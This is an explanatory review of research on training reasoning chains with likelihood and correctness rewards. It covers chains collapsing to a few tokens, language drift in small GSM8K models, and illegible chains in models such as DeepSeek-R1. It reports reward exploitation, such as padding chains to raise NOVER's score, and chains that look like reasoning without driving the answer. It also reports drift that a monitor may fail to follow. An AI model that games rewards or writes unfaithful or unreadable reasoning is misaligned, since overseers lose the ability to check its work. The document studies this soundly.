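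The perplexities differ because the rewards penalize confident errors differently. Suppose the reference answer has probability 0.01 after some chain, and an update lowers this to 0.0001. The expected correctness reward falls by only 0.0099. The log-probability falls by 4.6, which is more than the model could gain by raising the probability of the reference answer to another question from 0.02 to 1. So a model trained on log-probability learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This does little harm when the model gives its most likely answer, but a model that samples will sometimes give one of the others.

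Hedging may also loosen the connection between the chain and the answer. If a chain concludes that there are 7 apples, a hedging model still gives 6 and 8 some probability. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of how much the answer depends on the chain. After log-probability training, Llama's average log-probability per token of the MATH answers was −0.79 with one chain per question and −0.68 with the answer's probability averaged over 32 chains. After training with VeriFree's reward, the figures were −1.97 and −1.32.

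The one-chain and 32-chain estimates would be equal if every chain gave the answer the same probability. The smaller gap after log-probability training therefore suggests that the answer depended less on which chain the model wrote. The chains may have been more consistent with each other, or the model may have relied on them less, and these figures don't show which. The chains still mattered a great deal, because the model trained to answer without them got only 14.4% right.

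On both short-answer datasets, log-probability rewards shortened the chains early in training, but the chains then grew back. Llama's chains on MATH ended slightly shorter than they began, but chains in the other three combinations of model and dataset ended longer. Correctness training and VeriFree's reward produced no early dip.

### Long answers

On long answers, the chains never grew back. The lengths below include formatting tokens, so an empty chain counts as 5 tokens. In the column headings, "log-prob" means after training with the log-probability reward.

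| Model and data | Length before | Length, log-prob | Length, JEPO | Length, VeriFree | Perplexity before | Perplexity, log-prob | Perplexity, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 34 | 470 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 14 | 225 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 15 | 59 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

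Log-probability training improved the models' predictions of the answers exactly as much as supervised fine-tuning without a chain did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the method effectively becomes supervised fine-tuning once the chain is gone.

The few tokens that remained had no measurable effect on the answer. For Llama on proofs, the average log-probability per token was −1.1124 with either one or 32 chains per theorem. With JEPO, which left Llama with 34 tokens, it was −1.1104 with one chain and −1.1102 with 32. Either the chains for each theorem were all alike, or the differences between them hardly affected the log-probability.

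The proof chains stayed at full length under VeriFree's reward, but only because the model learned almost nothing from it. A 300-token proof whose tokens are about as predictable as these has a probability of around 10^−168, so the reward is practically zero for every chain.

The chains shrank even when the reward had no logarithm. Training on the average of the token probabilities cut them to between 9 and 15 tokens in all four combinations. VeriFree's reward also shortened the chains on Alpaca, perhaps because some Alpaca responses are short enough to have a probability well above zero. On these long-answer datasets, chains shrank whenever the reward gave the model something to learn from.

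### Why shorter chains won

Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 chains for each of 100 questions, and compared each chain's length with the log-probability of the reference answer after it. For a given question, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains, both on MATH and on the proofs. Training compares chains for the same question, so it made the shorter ones more likely.

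When they pooled the chains for all the proofs, the correlation was slightly positive, because differences between theorems hid the negative correlation within each one. When they used the plain probability on MATH instead of its logarithm, the average correlation within a question was also slightly positive, which fits the absence of an early dip with VeriFree's reward.

The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own chain of thought. It had little practice at writing such answers after a chain, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the chain may also hurt prediction by moving the answer further from the question.

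This explains why the chains shrink early in training but not why they stay short, which the Meta researchers say they cannot fully explain. They suggest that long chains are slow to train because the reward doesn't indicate which of several hundred tokens helped. If so, forcing the chains to stay long should have helped, but it didn't. They also suggest that a long answer gives the model many tokens to work things out internally, so it has less need for a written chain.

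The way the trainer scores a proof suggests a simpler reason. The model predicts each token of the reference proof given the earlier tokens, so by the fifth line it already has four correct lines to work from. A chain that finds the key idea helps mainly where the proof introduces that idea, and much of the remaining score depends on wording that no chain could predict. A short answer such as "33" has no earlier lines, so the chain has to supply all the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues propose building datasets with answers of intermediate length, which would help test this explanation and theirs.

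Either way, the result fits the latent-variable prediction that slight pressure is enough to shorten a chain the model doesn't need. Here the pressure came from the reward itself, with no separate length penalty.

### Attempts to keep the chain

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to stop the chains from disappearing.

First they added a KL penalty. A strong enough penalty preserved the chains, but it made the reference answers less probable than they were without the penalty.

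They also tried penalizing the model for each token a chain fell short of a minimum length, which ranged from 100 to 500 tokens. They set the penalty to roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening its chains in the first 40 steps. This also kept the chains longer, but performance fell by a similar amount.

The third remedy was a warm start, meant to get the model used to answering after a chain. They collected chains from the untrained model and fine-tuned it to give the reference answer after them, without training it on the chains themselves. When they then trained it with likelihood rewards on the proofs, its chains still got shorter but settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. Its perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning but was no better.

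Tang and colleagues had more success with JEPO on proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and both eventually predicted unseen proofs better than the same models after supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that these runs were about ten times as long as their own and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger. The empty chains at Meta may therefore be due more to limited compute than to the method itself.

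Tang and colleagues take their result as a sign that chains are useful for proofs. This is plausible, because a model with an empty chain would have had little advantage over supervised fine-tuning. They describe the chains for such data as high-level outlines but do not report their lengths. The result could also be due to varied context, which could reduce memorisation even if the chains contained nothing useful. In JEPO, the model learns each proof after many different chains, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it sees the proof after the same question every time. Pairing each theorem with chains written for a different theorem would test this explanation.

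Their choice of settings adds to the doubt. JEPO puts an adjustable weight on the part of each update that trains the model directly on the answer. Weights of 0.01 or less worked best on MATH, and Tang and colleagues suspect that a large weight makes the model memorise the answer regardless of the chain. But a weight of about 1 worked best on proofs, and removing this direct training made the results clearly worse. Much of the improvement on proofs therefore came from the part of training that can succeed without a good chain.

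NOVER is a more encouraging case because its chains did not vanish. Across the paper's three general reasoning datasets, accuracy was about the same for chains of 60 to 240 tokens. On another measure, the paper tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Natural Reasoning, using only questions with reference answers longer than one sentence. The model scored 38.2% after NOVER training, compared with 27.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 31.8% before any training.

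Several differences could explain why NOVER's chains did not shrink to almost nothing. NOVER uses a fairly strong KL penalty (coefficient 0.1) and never trains the model directly on the reference answer. It also used another language model to check whether answers were correct, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues judged long answers only by how well the model predicted the reference wording. The remedies that failed by that measure might have looked better if the answers had been graded for correctness.

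RLPR's original reward could also protect chains, because it subtracts the score with no chain and raises any negative result to zero. Meta's simplified version did neither. With both steps, a long chain that makes the answer less probable earns the same as an empty one, so the model gains nothing by dropping the chain. The floor at zero is essential because subtraction alone changes nothing when the trainer compares only chains for the same question. NOVER omits the subtraction as redundant for this reason.

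### What an almost empty chain offers a reader

An almost empty chain explains nothing, but it doesn't mislead either. Someone who sees four tokens before a proof knows there is no reasoning to inspect and can check the proof itself. More is lost with requests like those in Alpaca, where the response may be advice with no steps to check. A monitor looking for signs of bad intent would also find nothing in the chain, though it would be obvious that the reasoning was missing.

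The chains that the remedies preserved could be worse for a reader than the ones that shrank, because a reader would naturally take them as the thinking behind the proof. After the warm start, the model wrote 100 to 200 tokens before each proof but predicted the proof no better than a model that wrote none. The text may have influenced the proof in ways that the average score doesn't show, but it isn't safe to assume that it did.

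Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured chain length and answer quality, but not readability or faithfulness. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the 300-token chains that remained on MATH became harder to follow or stopped reflecting how the model reached its answers.

### What the other papers found in their chains

None of the four methods shows the model the reference answer, so the model can't copy it into the chain as Phan and colleagues' guide did. But it can still guess the answer early and write the rest of the chain to fit that guess.

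Zhou and colleagues report that chains generally grew longer with VeriFree. For example, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average response on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, grew from 825 tokens before training to 1,241 after it. They did not count how often the model guessed answers or produced degenerate text, but the three responses they print from the trained model are all easy to read.

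Two of these three responses give the answer in the first sentence, which is natural because their questions test recall. One identifies Cepheid variables, a kind of pulsating star, as the objects astronomers use with the period–luminosity relation to measure distances. It then explains the relation, lists four steps for using it, and repeats the answer. Most of this explanation is correct, but the model probably didn't need any of it to find the answer. It also places the discovery in the Large Magellanic Cloud, although Henrietta Leavitt established the relation with stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud. This mistake doesn't affect the answer. The remaining response, to a multiple-choice question about moral development, goes through ten options, hesitates between two of them, and checks its choice before answering.

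Yu and colleagues mainly report accuracy for RLPR. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6% across seven tests with RLPR and 49.4% with their own run of VeriFree. They mention in passing that when they trained Gemma and Llama models, they lowered the sampling temperature and removed the separate thinking section from the response format to prevent degraded text.

NOVER contains the clearest account of bad chains. When the researchers trained with a simplified version of the method, some runs produced overlong, garbled chains that broke the required format. In others, the model almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the question's academic subject. The paper attributes both failures to scoring the chains with a separate copy of the model, which fell out of date as the model in training changed.

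NOVER's formula may have contributed to the overlong text. It divides the answer's log-probability by a factor N that grows with the chain, so a longer chain scores better when the answer is equally probable. With natural logarithms, a 100-token chain and a 1,000-token chain receive the same score if the answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.37 after the first and only 0.24 after the second. Padding could therefore raise the reward even if it made the answer less likely. The full method updates the scoring copy regularly, gives no reward to chains in the wrong format, and adds the bonus for shorter chains. With these changes, training ran for more than 200,000 steps without either failure.

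In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Likelihood rewards are only partly independent, because the reference answer comes from outside the model but the model or a copy of it computes the probability of that answer. Text that affects only the model's own predictions can therefore still earn reward.

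Even the stable version of NOVER changed how the model reasoned. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify chains from different stages of training by type of reasoning. Before training, the model mostly broke problems into parts. As training went on, more chains stated facts or intermediate conclusions directly, which the paper attributes to the bonus for shorter chains. These chains are quicker to read but give a reader fewer steps to check.

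NOVER also includes a rare human evaluation of text trained this way. The researchers had a model write a story for autistic children, then assess it against a set of writing guidelines. They treated the story as the chain and the guidelines as the reference answer, so the story earned reward for making the guidelines more probable. Human judges compared 100 of these stories with stories from a model trained in the usual way, and preferred the new ones on every guideline, including clear structure and unambiguous language. A likelihood reward can therefore make a chain more readable, at least when the reference answer describes clear writing.

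## Language drift in small models trained on GSM8K

Unlike Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Sullivan and Koller studied readability directly in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). They trained three small models on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. Two of the models ended up producing reasoning chains that other models followed less well than chains learned from human solutions. Sullivan and Koller also argue mathematically that limiting this kind of change always limits reward. That is a much stronger claim, and its proof does not depend on what happens to the chain.

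They call the change language drift, meaning that a model's wording, or what its words mean, moves away from ordinary human usage. The term comes from earlier experiments in which pairs of networks had to communicate to earn a reward.

### Agents that changed what words meant

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used two translation networks. The first translated a French picture caption into English, and the second translated the English into German without seeing the French. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. This is the same log-probability reward, with the English message serving as the chain of thought and the French caption as a question that the answering network can't see. Both networks had already learned from human translations, so the messages started as ordinary English.

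The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English message | German output |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original translation training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks, reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus rewards for probable English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

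Training both networks on the reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. Most of the German improvement did not require changing the English, since training only the second network raised the German score by 6 points.

In one run, the first network came to write "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a human translator had written "child". For a child on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second network correctly produced the German for "a child is sitting on a rock". Nothing in the training data connected the two words. The relabelling proof showed that the objective permits such a swap, and in this run training produced one.

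Rewarding probable English made the messages more fluent but did not guarantee that they kept their meaning, so Lee, Cho and Kiela also rewarded messages that an image-matching model could pair with the right picture. They found that the two rewards improved both languages, and suggest that the rewards helped by narrowing the search to a more stable set of messages.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it. When the speaker learned from reward alone, with no training on human language, its partner picked correctly 98% of the time, but people did no better than chance. People did better with a speaker that had first learned to write captions. They picked the right picture 78% of the time from its original captions, but reward training lowered this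 to 62%, or 69% with a KL penalty. People did best, at 86%, with a speaker that kept the caption writer frozen and learned only which of its captions to choose.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical. In semantic drift, the words stop fitting what they describe, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the listener infers a meaning that a person would not, which can happen even when the message is fully legible. For example, a speaker restricted to captions written by people chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. The trained listener still picked the right picture, presumably because the pair had settled on some extra meaning, such as a yellow hat.

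These were small recurrent networks, and unlike in a language model, the writer and the reader did not share weights. But the experiments show that rewarding success can change the meaning of words a network has already learned from people.

### A definition of drift and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller define drift as a KL divergence. Let h(z,y|x) be the probability that human text follows question x with chain z and answer y, and let p(z,y|x) be the model's probability of writing the same. The drift is the average over questions of

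Σ h(z,y|x) log [h(z,y|x) / p(z,y|x)].

Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. Nobody can compute h, so drift is useful only for theory. It also runs in the opposite direction to the usual KL penalty. It averages over text that people write rather than text that the trained model writes, so it becomes large when the model stops writing things that people do write.

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about language drift. They assume that texts have limited length and that every possible chain and answer has at least a tiny probability in human text.

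Sullivan and Koller prove that training on correctness rewards permits unlimited drift. They blend the starting model with a model that always writes the least human-like chain and then the right answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift increases without limit. They treat any sequence of models whose reward never falls as a training run, so the proof doesn't show that gradient steps would lead to this drift. They note that the reward makes drift possible but doesn't by itself cause it.

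The proof would also work with a readable chain. A model that wrote the same perfect textbook solution to a question every time would have infinite drift, because it would give no probability to the other solutions people write. Drift in this sense therefore includes a loss of variety, even if every remaining solution is clear. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that current correctness training does reduce variety, since models consistently lose access to more correct solutions than they gain.

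Supervised training on written-out solutions, by contrast, keeps drift below a fixed limit. A model trained this way must still give reasonable probability to the solutions in its training distribution, which overlap with human text. But the limit can be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training distribution. For a 100-word text in which each word is twice as likely in human language, the ratio is 2^100, or about 10^30.

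The proof also assumes that the training distribution gives every possible solution some probability. A real dataset often has only one solution per question, and a model that memorises that solution can give all the others almost no probability. Sullivan and Koller accept that one supervised run may drift further than one run trained on correctness rewards.

Their most important theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers must accept more and more drift if they want to keep improving the most capable models by rewarding correct answers.

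### Certainty about the answer counts as drift

The model with the highest possible reward gives the best answer with probability 1. Human text gives other answers some probability, so this ideal model has infinite drift. Blending a little of it into the best model within some limit on drift raises the reward. The blend must therefore exceed the limit, since otherwise the original model would not have been the best within it. The proof uses only the fact that the ideal model gives the best answer with probability 1.

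The trouble is that the definition covers answers as well as chains. The divergence splits into two parts:

drift = drift in the chains + average drift in the answer after each chain.

Suppose that after every chain, human text gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and a slip with probability 0.1. A model writes exactly the same chains, equally often, but gives the right answer with probability 0.999999. The first part is zero, and the second is

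0.9 log(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.000001) ≈ −0.09 + 1.15 = 1.06 nats.

The model has drifted by 1.06 nats without changing a word of its chains. If it becomes certain enough to err only once in 10^12 answers, the drift rises to 2.44 nats. The drift can keep rising indefinitely, but the reward has less than one part in a million left to gain, so a drift limit of 1.06 nats would barely reduce the reward this model could reach.

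Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a frontier task that people usually get wrong. The reasoning chains people write for such a task mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept writing these chains but followed them with right answers would be using them to mean something new.

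This would indeed be a problem for a reader, although the model might simply be ignoring the chain. But the model has another option, which is to write the better human chains more often. Suppose that one human solution in a hundred reaches the right answer. A model could write solutions of that kind 99% of the time and the unsuccessful kind 1% of the time, keeping the proportions within each kind the same as in human text. Its drift would be

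0.01 log(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.50 nats,

which is the least possible for any model that is right 99% of the time on this task. Every one of its chains is something a person might have written, with the usual meaning. The definition counts any change in what the model writes, so better reasoning in plain English and a private code can have the same drift.

The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. In the direction used by the usual KL penalty, a model that always gives the right answer in the first example is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, from human text, so a limit just above that would not reduce its reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty must reduce a model's reward, though a strong one often does in practice.

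Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't shown how much drift practical training requires, and they report no experiment on this theorem. In other experiments, keeping a model to ordinary language has had mixed effects on performance. In the translation relay, the constraints on English raised the German score. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a model trained on Ukrainian problems switched to reasoning in English. A reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch but modestly reduced accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small-model experiment in which training on accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. The effect seems to depend on the task and the constraint, so people will have to measure it case by case.

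### Three base models on GSM8K

Sullivan and Koller used the base models Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Base models have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. These models do badly enough on grade-school mathematics that GSM8K can stand in for a hard, unfamiliar task, and the dataset includes human-written solutions for comparison.

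They trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers (using DAPO, a variant of GRPO) and by supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs. Because the two methods reached different accuracies, they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy as well as the best checkpoint from each run.

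They then tested how well other models could follow the chains. They cut each chain off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the fragments, without the question, to three small instruction-trained models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. These readers had to predict the final answer of the model that wrote the chain, whether or not that answer was correct.

The legibility difference in the table is the area between two curves that plot the readers' success against fragment length. A negative number means the readers followed the correctness-trained model's chains less well than the supervised model's.

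| Model | Accuracy before training | After correctness training | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Base models often continue after answering a question, inventing and solving another one. The accuracies before training count a question as correct if the model's first answer was right, even if the model then kept writing.

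The size of the effect is hard to judge because Sullivan and Koller don't give the scale of the areas. In a related comparison, described below, Qwen's area was +0.56. If the full chain counts as 1, the average gap there would have to be about 62 percentage points, which is hardly possible when the shortest fragments reveal almost nothing. Each tenth of the chain probably counts as 1 instead. On that scale, the average gap is about 3 percentage points for Llama and 2 for Gemma, and the gap is probably larger for the later fragments.

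The sample chains that Sullivan and Koller print are odd but still English, which fits a modest effect. One question asks the cost of grooming a dog when the groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. In the chain from the correctness-trained Llama, the $100 becomes the cost of the dog, and subtracting $30 gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another example, two customers buy two DVDs each, and the chain gives "the total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs" as 4. A third chain calculates 2 fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23". All three final answers are right, and a patient reader can see what happened. The use of "customers" for a count of DVDs looks like a mild case of the semantic drift that turned the ground into a tree, though it could be an ordinary slip by a weak model.

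The chains became harder to follow, but the models still used them. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain with one of similar length written for a different question, the probability of the original answer in the correctness-trained runs fell by roughly 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. This supports what Jia and colleagues call necessity, but it doesn't test whether the chains left anything out.

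### Runs that read each other less well

Sullivan and Koller repeated the test, but each run's readers were now the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method. If correctness training always pushed a model towards the same new dialect, those runs should have been able to read it well.

For Llama and Gemma, the correctness-trained runs were worse at reading each other's reasoning than the supervised runs were, with differences of −0.17 for Llama and −0.09 for Gemma (−0.15 and −0.14 at matched accuracy). For Qwen, the correctness-trained runs were better, with a difference of +0.56 (+0.39 at matched accuracy). Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. They warn that a monitor trained on the same data as the model it watches might still be unable to follow that model's reasoning.

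A less worrying explanation is that the correctness-trained runs may have ended up with five different styles of plain English. They had no common text to imitate, while the supervised runs all picked up a shared style from the same human solutions. Having people read chains from several runs would help to distinguish different styles from different codes.

### What the guesses measure

The readers' success depends on several things besides how clear a chain is, including the order of its steps. In the DVD problem, the supervised chain starts calculating immediately, while the correctness-trained chain starts with the number of customers on Tuesday, which isn't needed for the answer. A reader who sees only the first third of each chain will do better with the supervised one, although both are easy to follow in full.

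Another factor is the kind of mistake the writer makes. After correctness training, Llama gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions and Gemma to 88%, so the readers were mostly trying to predict errors. A reader that does the arithmetic correctly will often fail to predict them. Matching the checkpoints for accuracy makes the number of errors similar, but one method's errors may still be more erratic than the other's.

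The comparison also covers only two trained models and gives no legibility score for the base model. A negative difference could mean that correctness training made chains less legible, or that imitating tidy human solutions made them more legible. The readers may have learned from many solutions in GSM8K's style, which would give the supervised chains a further advantage.

Sullivan and Koller's test is partly based on one that Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) developed in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave partial chains from 12 larger reasoning models to weaker models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. A chain could score well just by stating its answer early, so they also ranked the models using only the fragments before the answer first appeared. The ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.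 It also largely held after an adjustment for length. These checks make the general approach more credible, but Sullivan and Koller report no equivalent checks for their own comparison.

Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write chains that helped weaker readers less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its chains ranked second to last in helping weaker readers. They were also among the least repetitive, so they may have helped less partly because they left out steps that only weaker readers need.

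Tests with human readers provide better evidence on the same kind of problem. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics with a correctness reward and a small KL penalty, and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer.

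This experiment compares a model with an earlier version of the same model and uses people as readers, so it is stronger evidence of lost legibility than the GSM8K experiment with small models. The 45-second time limit matters, though, because anyone given so little time will do worse on a longer solution, even a clear one.

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to a much smaller model, which they trained to catch deliberate errors. The contractors found the resulting solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's. Accuracy improved, but less than with the correctness reward alone, a shortfall they call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the tax, in which one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check.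 This doesn't affect the solver's accuracy, but the method has not yet been tested in a human evaluation. The rewritten solution helps readers check the answer, but they would still need the original chain to see how the solver got there.

### New tasks and familiar language

The contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study lost the most accuracy on questions that the model could not reliably solve. This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, training only has to make its good solutions more common, which researchers call sharpening. If it can't, it has to find new behaviour, and a reward that ignores wording does nothing to keep that behaviour in ordinary language.

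Qwen fits the sharpening case because it could already solve 61% of the questions before training, and about two-thirds of its measured improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma, which started at 8% and 3%, were the two models whose reasoning chains became less legible than those from supervised training.

Reinforcement learning may instead tend to keep a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning with a plain correctness reward and no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had stayed closer to the original and kept more of its earlier abilities.

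Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own samples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the same explanation. If a trainer samples from a model and keeps only the correct outputs, the result is the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL divergence from that model. This is also the posterior that STaR's filter is meant to sample from. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying conditions, repeated training ends at the always-correct model closest to the original. This is a further reason to expect a model to keep using ordinary English when a private code works no better.

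Sullivan and Koller accept this for familiar tasks and treat new ones as the exception. Their reinforcement learning produced less legible chains than supervised training did. This can be consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' results because Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance from the base model, while Sullivan and Koller measure it from human solutions. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's solutions moves a model towards human solutions by design, even if that takes it far from its original outputs. Staying close to a base model that solves 3% of the problems does not guarantee good explanations.

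Three models are too few to establish the hypothesis. Qwen differs from the other two in its pretraining and its final accuracy, and either could account for the legibility results. It is also hard to tell when a task is new to a model, since correctness training needs some correct answers to reinforce. If Llama had an 8% chance of answering each question correctly, a group of 64 attempts would contain at least one correct answer 99.5% of the time, so its improvement to 23% could also be sharpening.

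A better test would change the task and keep the model the same. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports such a test for a different kind of drift, a switch from Korean to English, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems translated into Korean. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, 94% of the words in the model's GSM8K chains were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the share fell to 14.5% after the same number of steps, and most of the other words were English. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on a harder test.

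The model probably drifted because some attempts wandered into English, were correct more often, and so earned more reward. The private shorthand in the four-chain example spread in the same way. Harder problems caused more drift here, as Sullivan and Koller would expect. But the model drifted towards the language it already reasoned in best, which is closer to Shenfeld and colleagues' account than to inventing a new language. The change made the chains less readable for Korean readers but more readable for English readers. Running the same comparison on English problems would be a fairer test of whether difficulty alone makes chains unreadable, because the model has no stronger human language to switch to.

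## Unreadable passages in released reasoning models

The reasoning of large models trained on outcomes has also become less readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought after training that rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. Some later models have written strings of English words that make no sense together. These models are far more capable than the small ones trained on GSM8K, but developers disclose little about how they trained most of them, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from their chains of thought.

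### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language-consistency reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model. The researchers skipped the usual supervised stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded the model equally for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

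Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. Readers can easily follow these changes, but DeepSeek also reports poor readability and occasional mixing of English and Chinese within a single chain. It suggests that the languages mixed because the base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages.

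The training included a KL penalty with the usual small coefficient of 0.001, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current version of the model in training. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from moving far from its own recent behaviour, but did little to keep it near the base model. Over the whole run, many small shifts away from ordinary wording could add up with little penalty.

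For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the chain that are in the target language. If the target language is English, a 200-word chain with ten Chinese words scores 0.95 instead of 1. If a correct answer is worth 1, using those ten words increases the expected total reward only when they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The language-consistency reward doesn't depend on whether the words make sense, so a list of unrelated English words would also score 1.

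DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same either way, but coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek shows these results as curves and does not state how much coding performance fell.

It does give scores for the stages of R1's development. After R1-Zero, the researchers returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable, conversational chains. They then applied reinforcement learning with the language-consistency reward, and later did more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

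| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

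The final R1 beat R1-Zero at coding and following instructions, and narrowly on AIME, but scored lower on CNMO and GPQA. Making the chains readable may have caused that gap, but so may less training, since R1-Zero used about 101,000 GPU-hours and R1 only 41,000. DeepSeek attributes the large drop in performance after training on the readable examples to the small number of examples.

### Jose's comparison of 14 models

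Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 reasoning models, using a language model to check for meaningless text. R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often produced chains that contained nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, but their final responses were coherent. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible.

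On Jose's scale, where higher scores mean less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs scored about 3.3. R1's score is surprisingly close to R1-Zero's, since DeepSeek had taken several steps to make R1 readable. Those steps may have reduced language mixing without removing much of the nonsense, which the language-consistency reward can't detect.

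Jose also found that larger models' reasoning tended to be less legible than that of smaller models trained the same way, and that legibility fell as questions got harder. Sullivan and Koller would expect this effect of difficulty if drift comes from learning to solve unfamiliar problems. But harder questions also lead to longer chains of thought, which give the text more opportunity to degenerate.

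To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut chains off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose takes as evidence that the illegible text contributes to performance. The drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because cutting a chain short can also remove readable reasoning that came later, and a model interrupted halfway through a hard problem will usually do worse even if the removed text was readable. Better tests would be to replace only the garbled passages with filler of the same length, or to cut readable chains at the same points.

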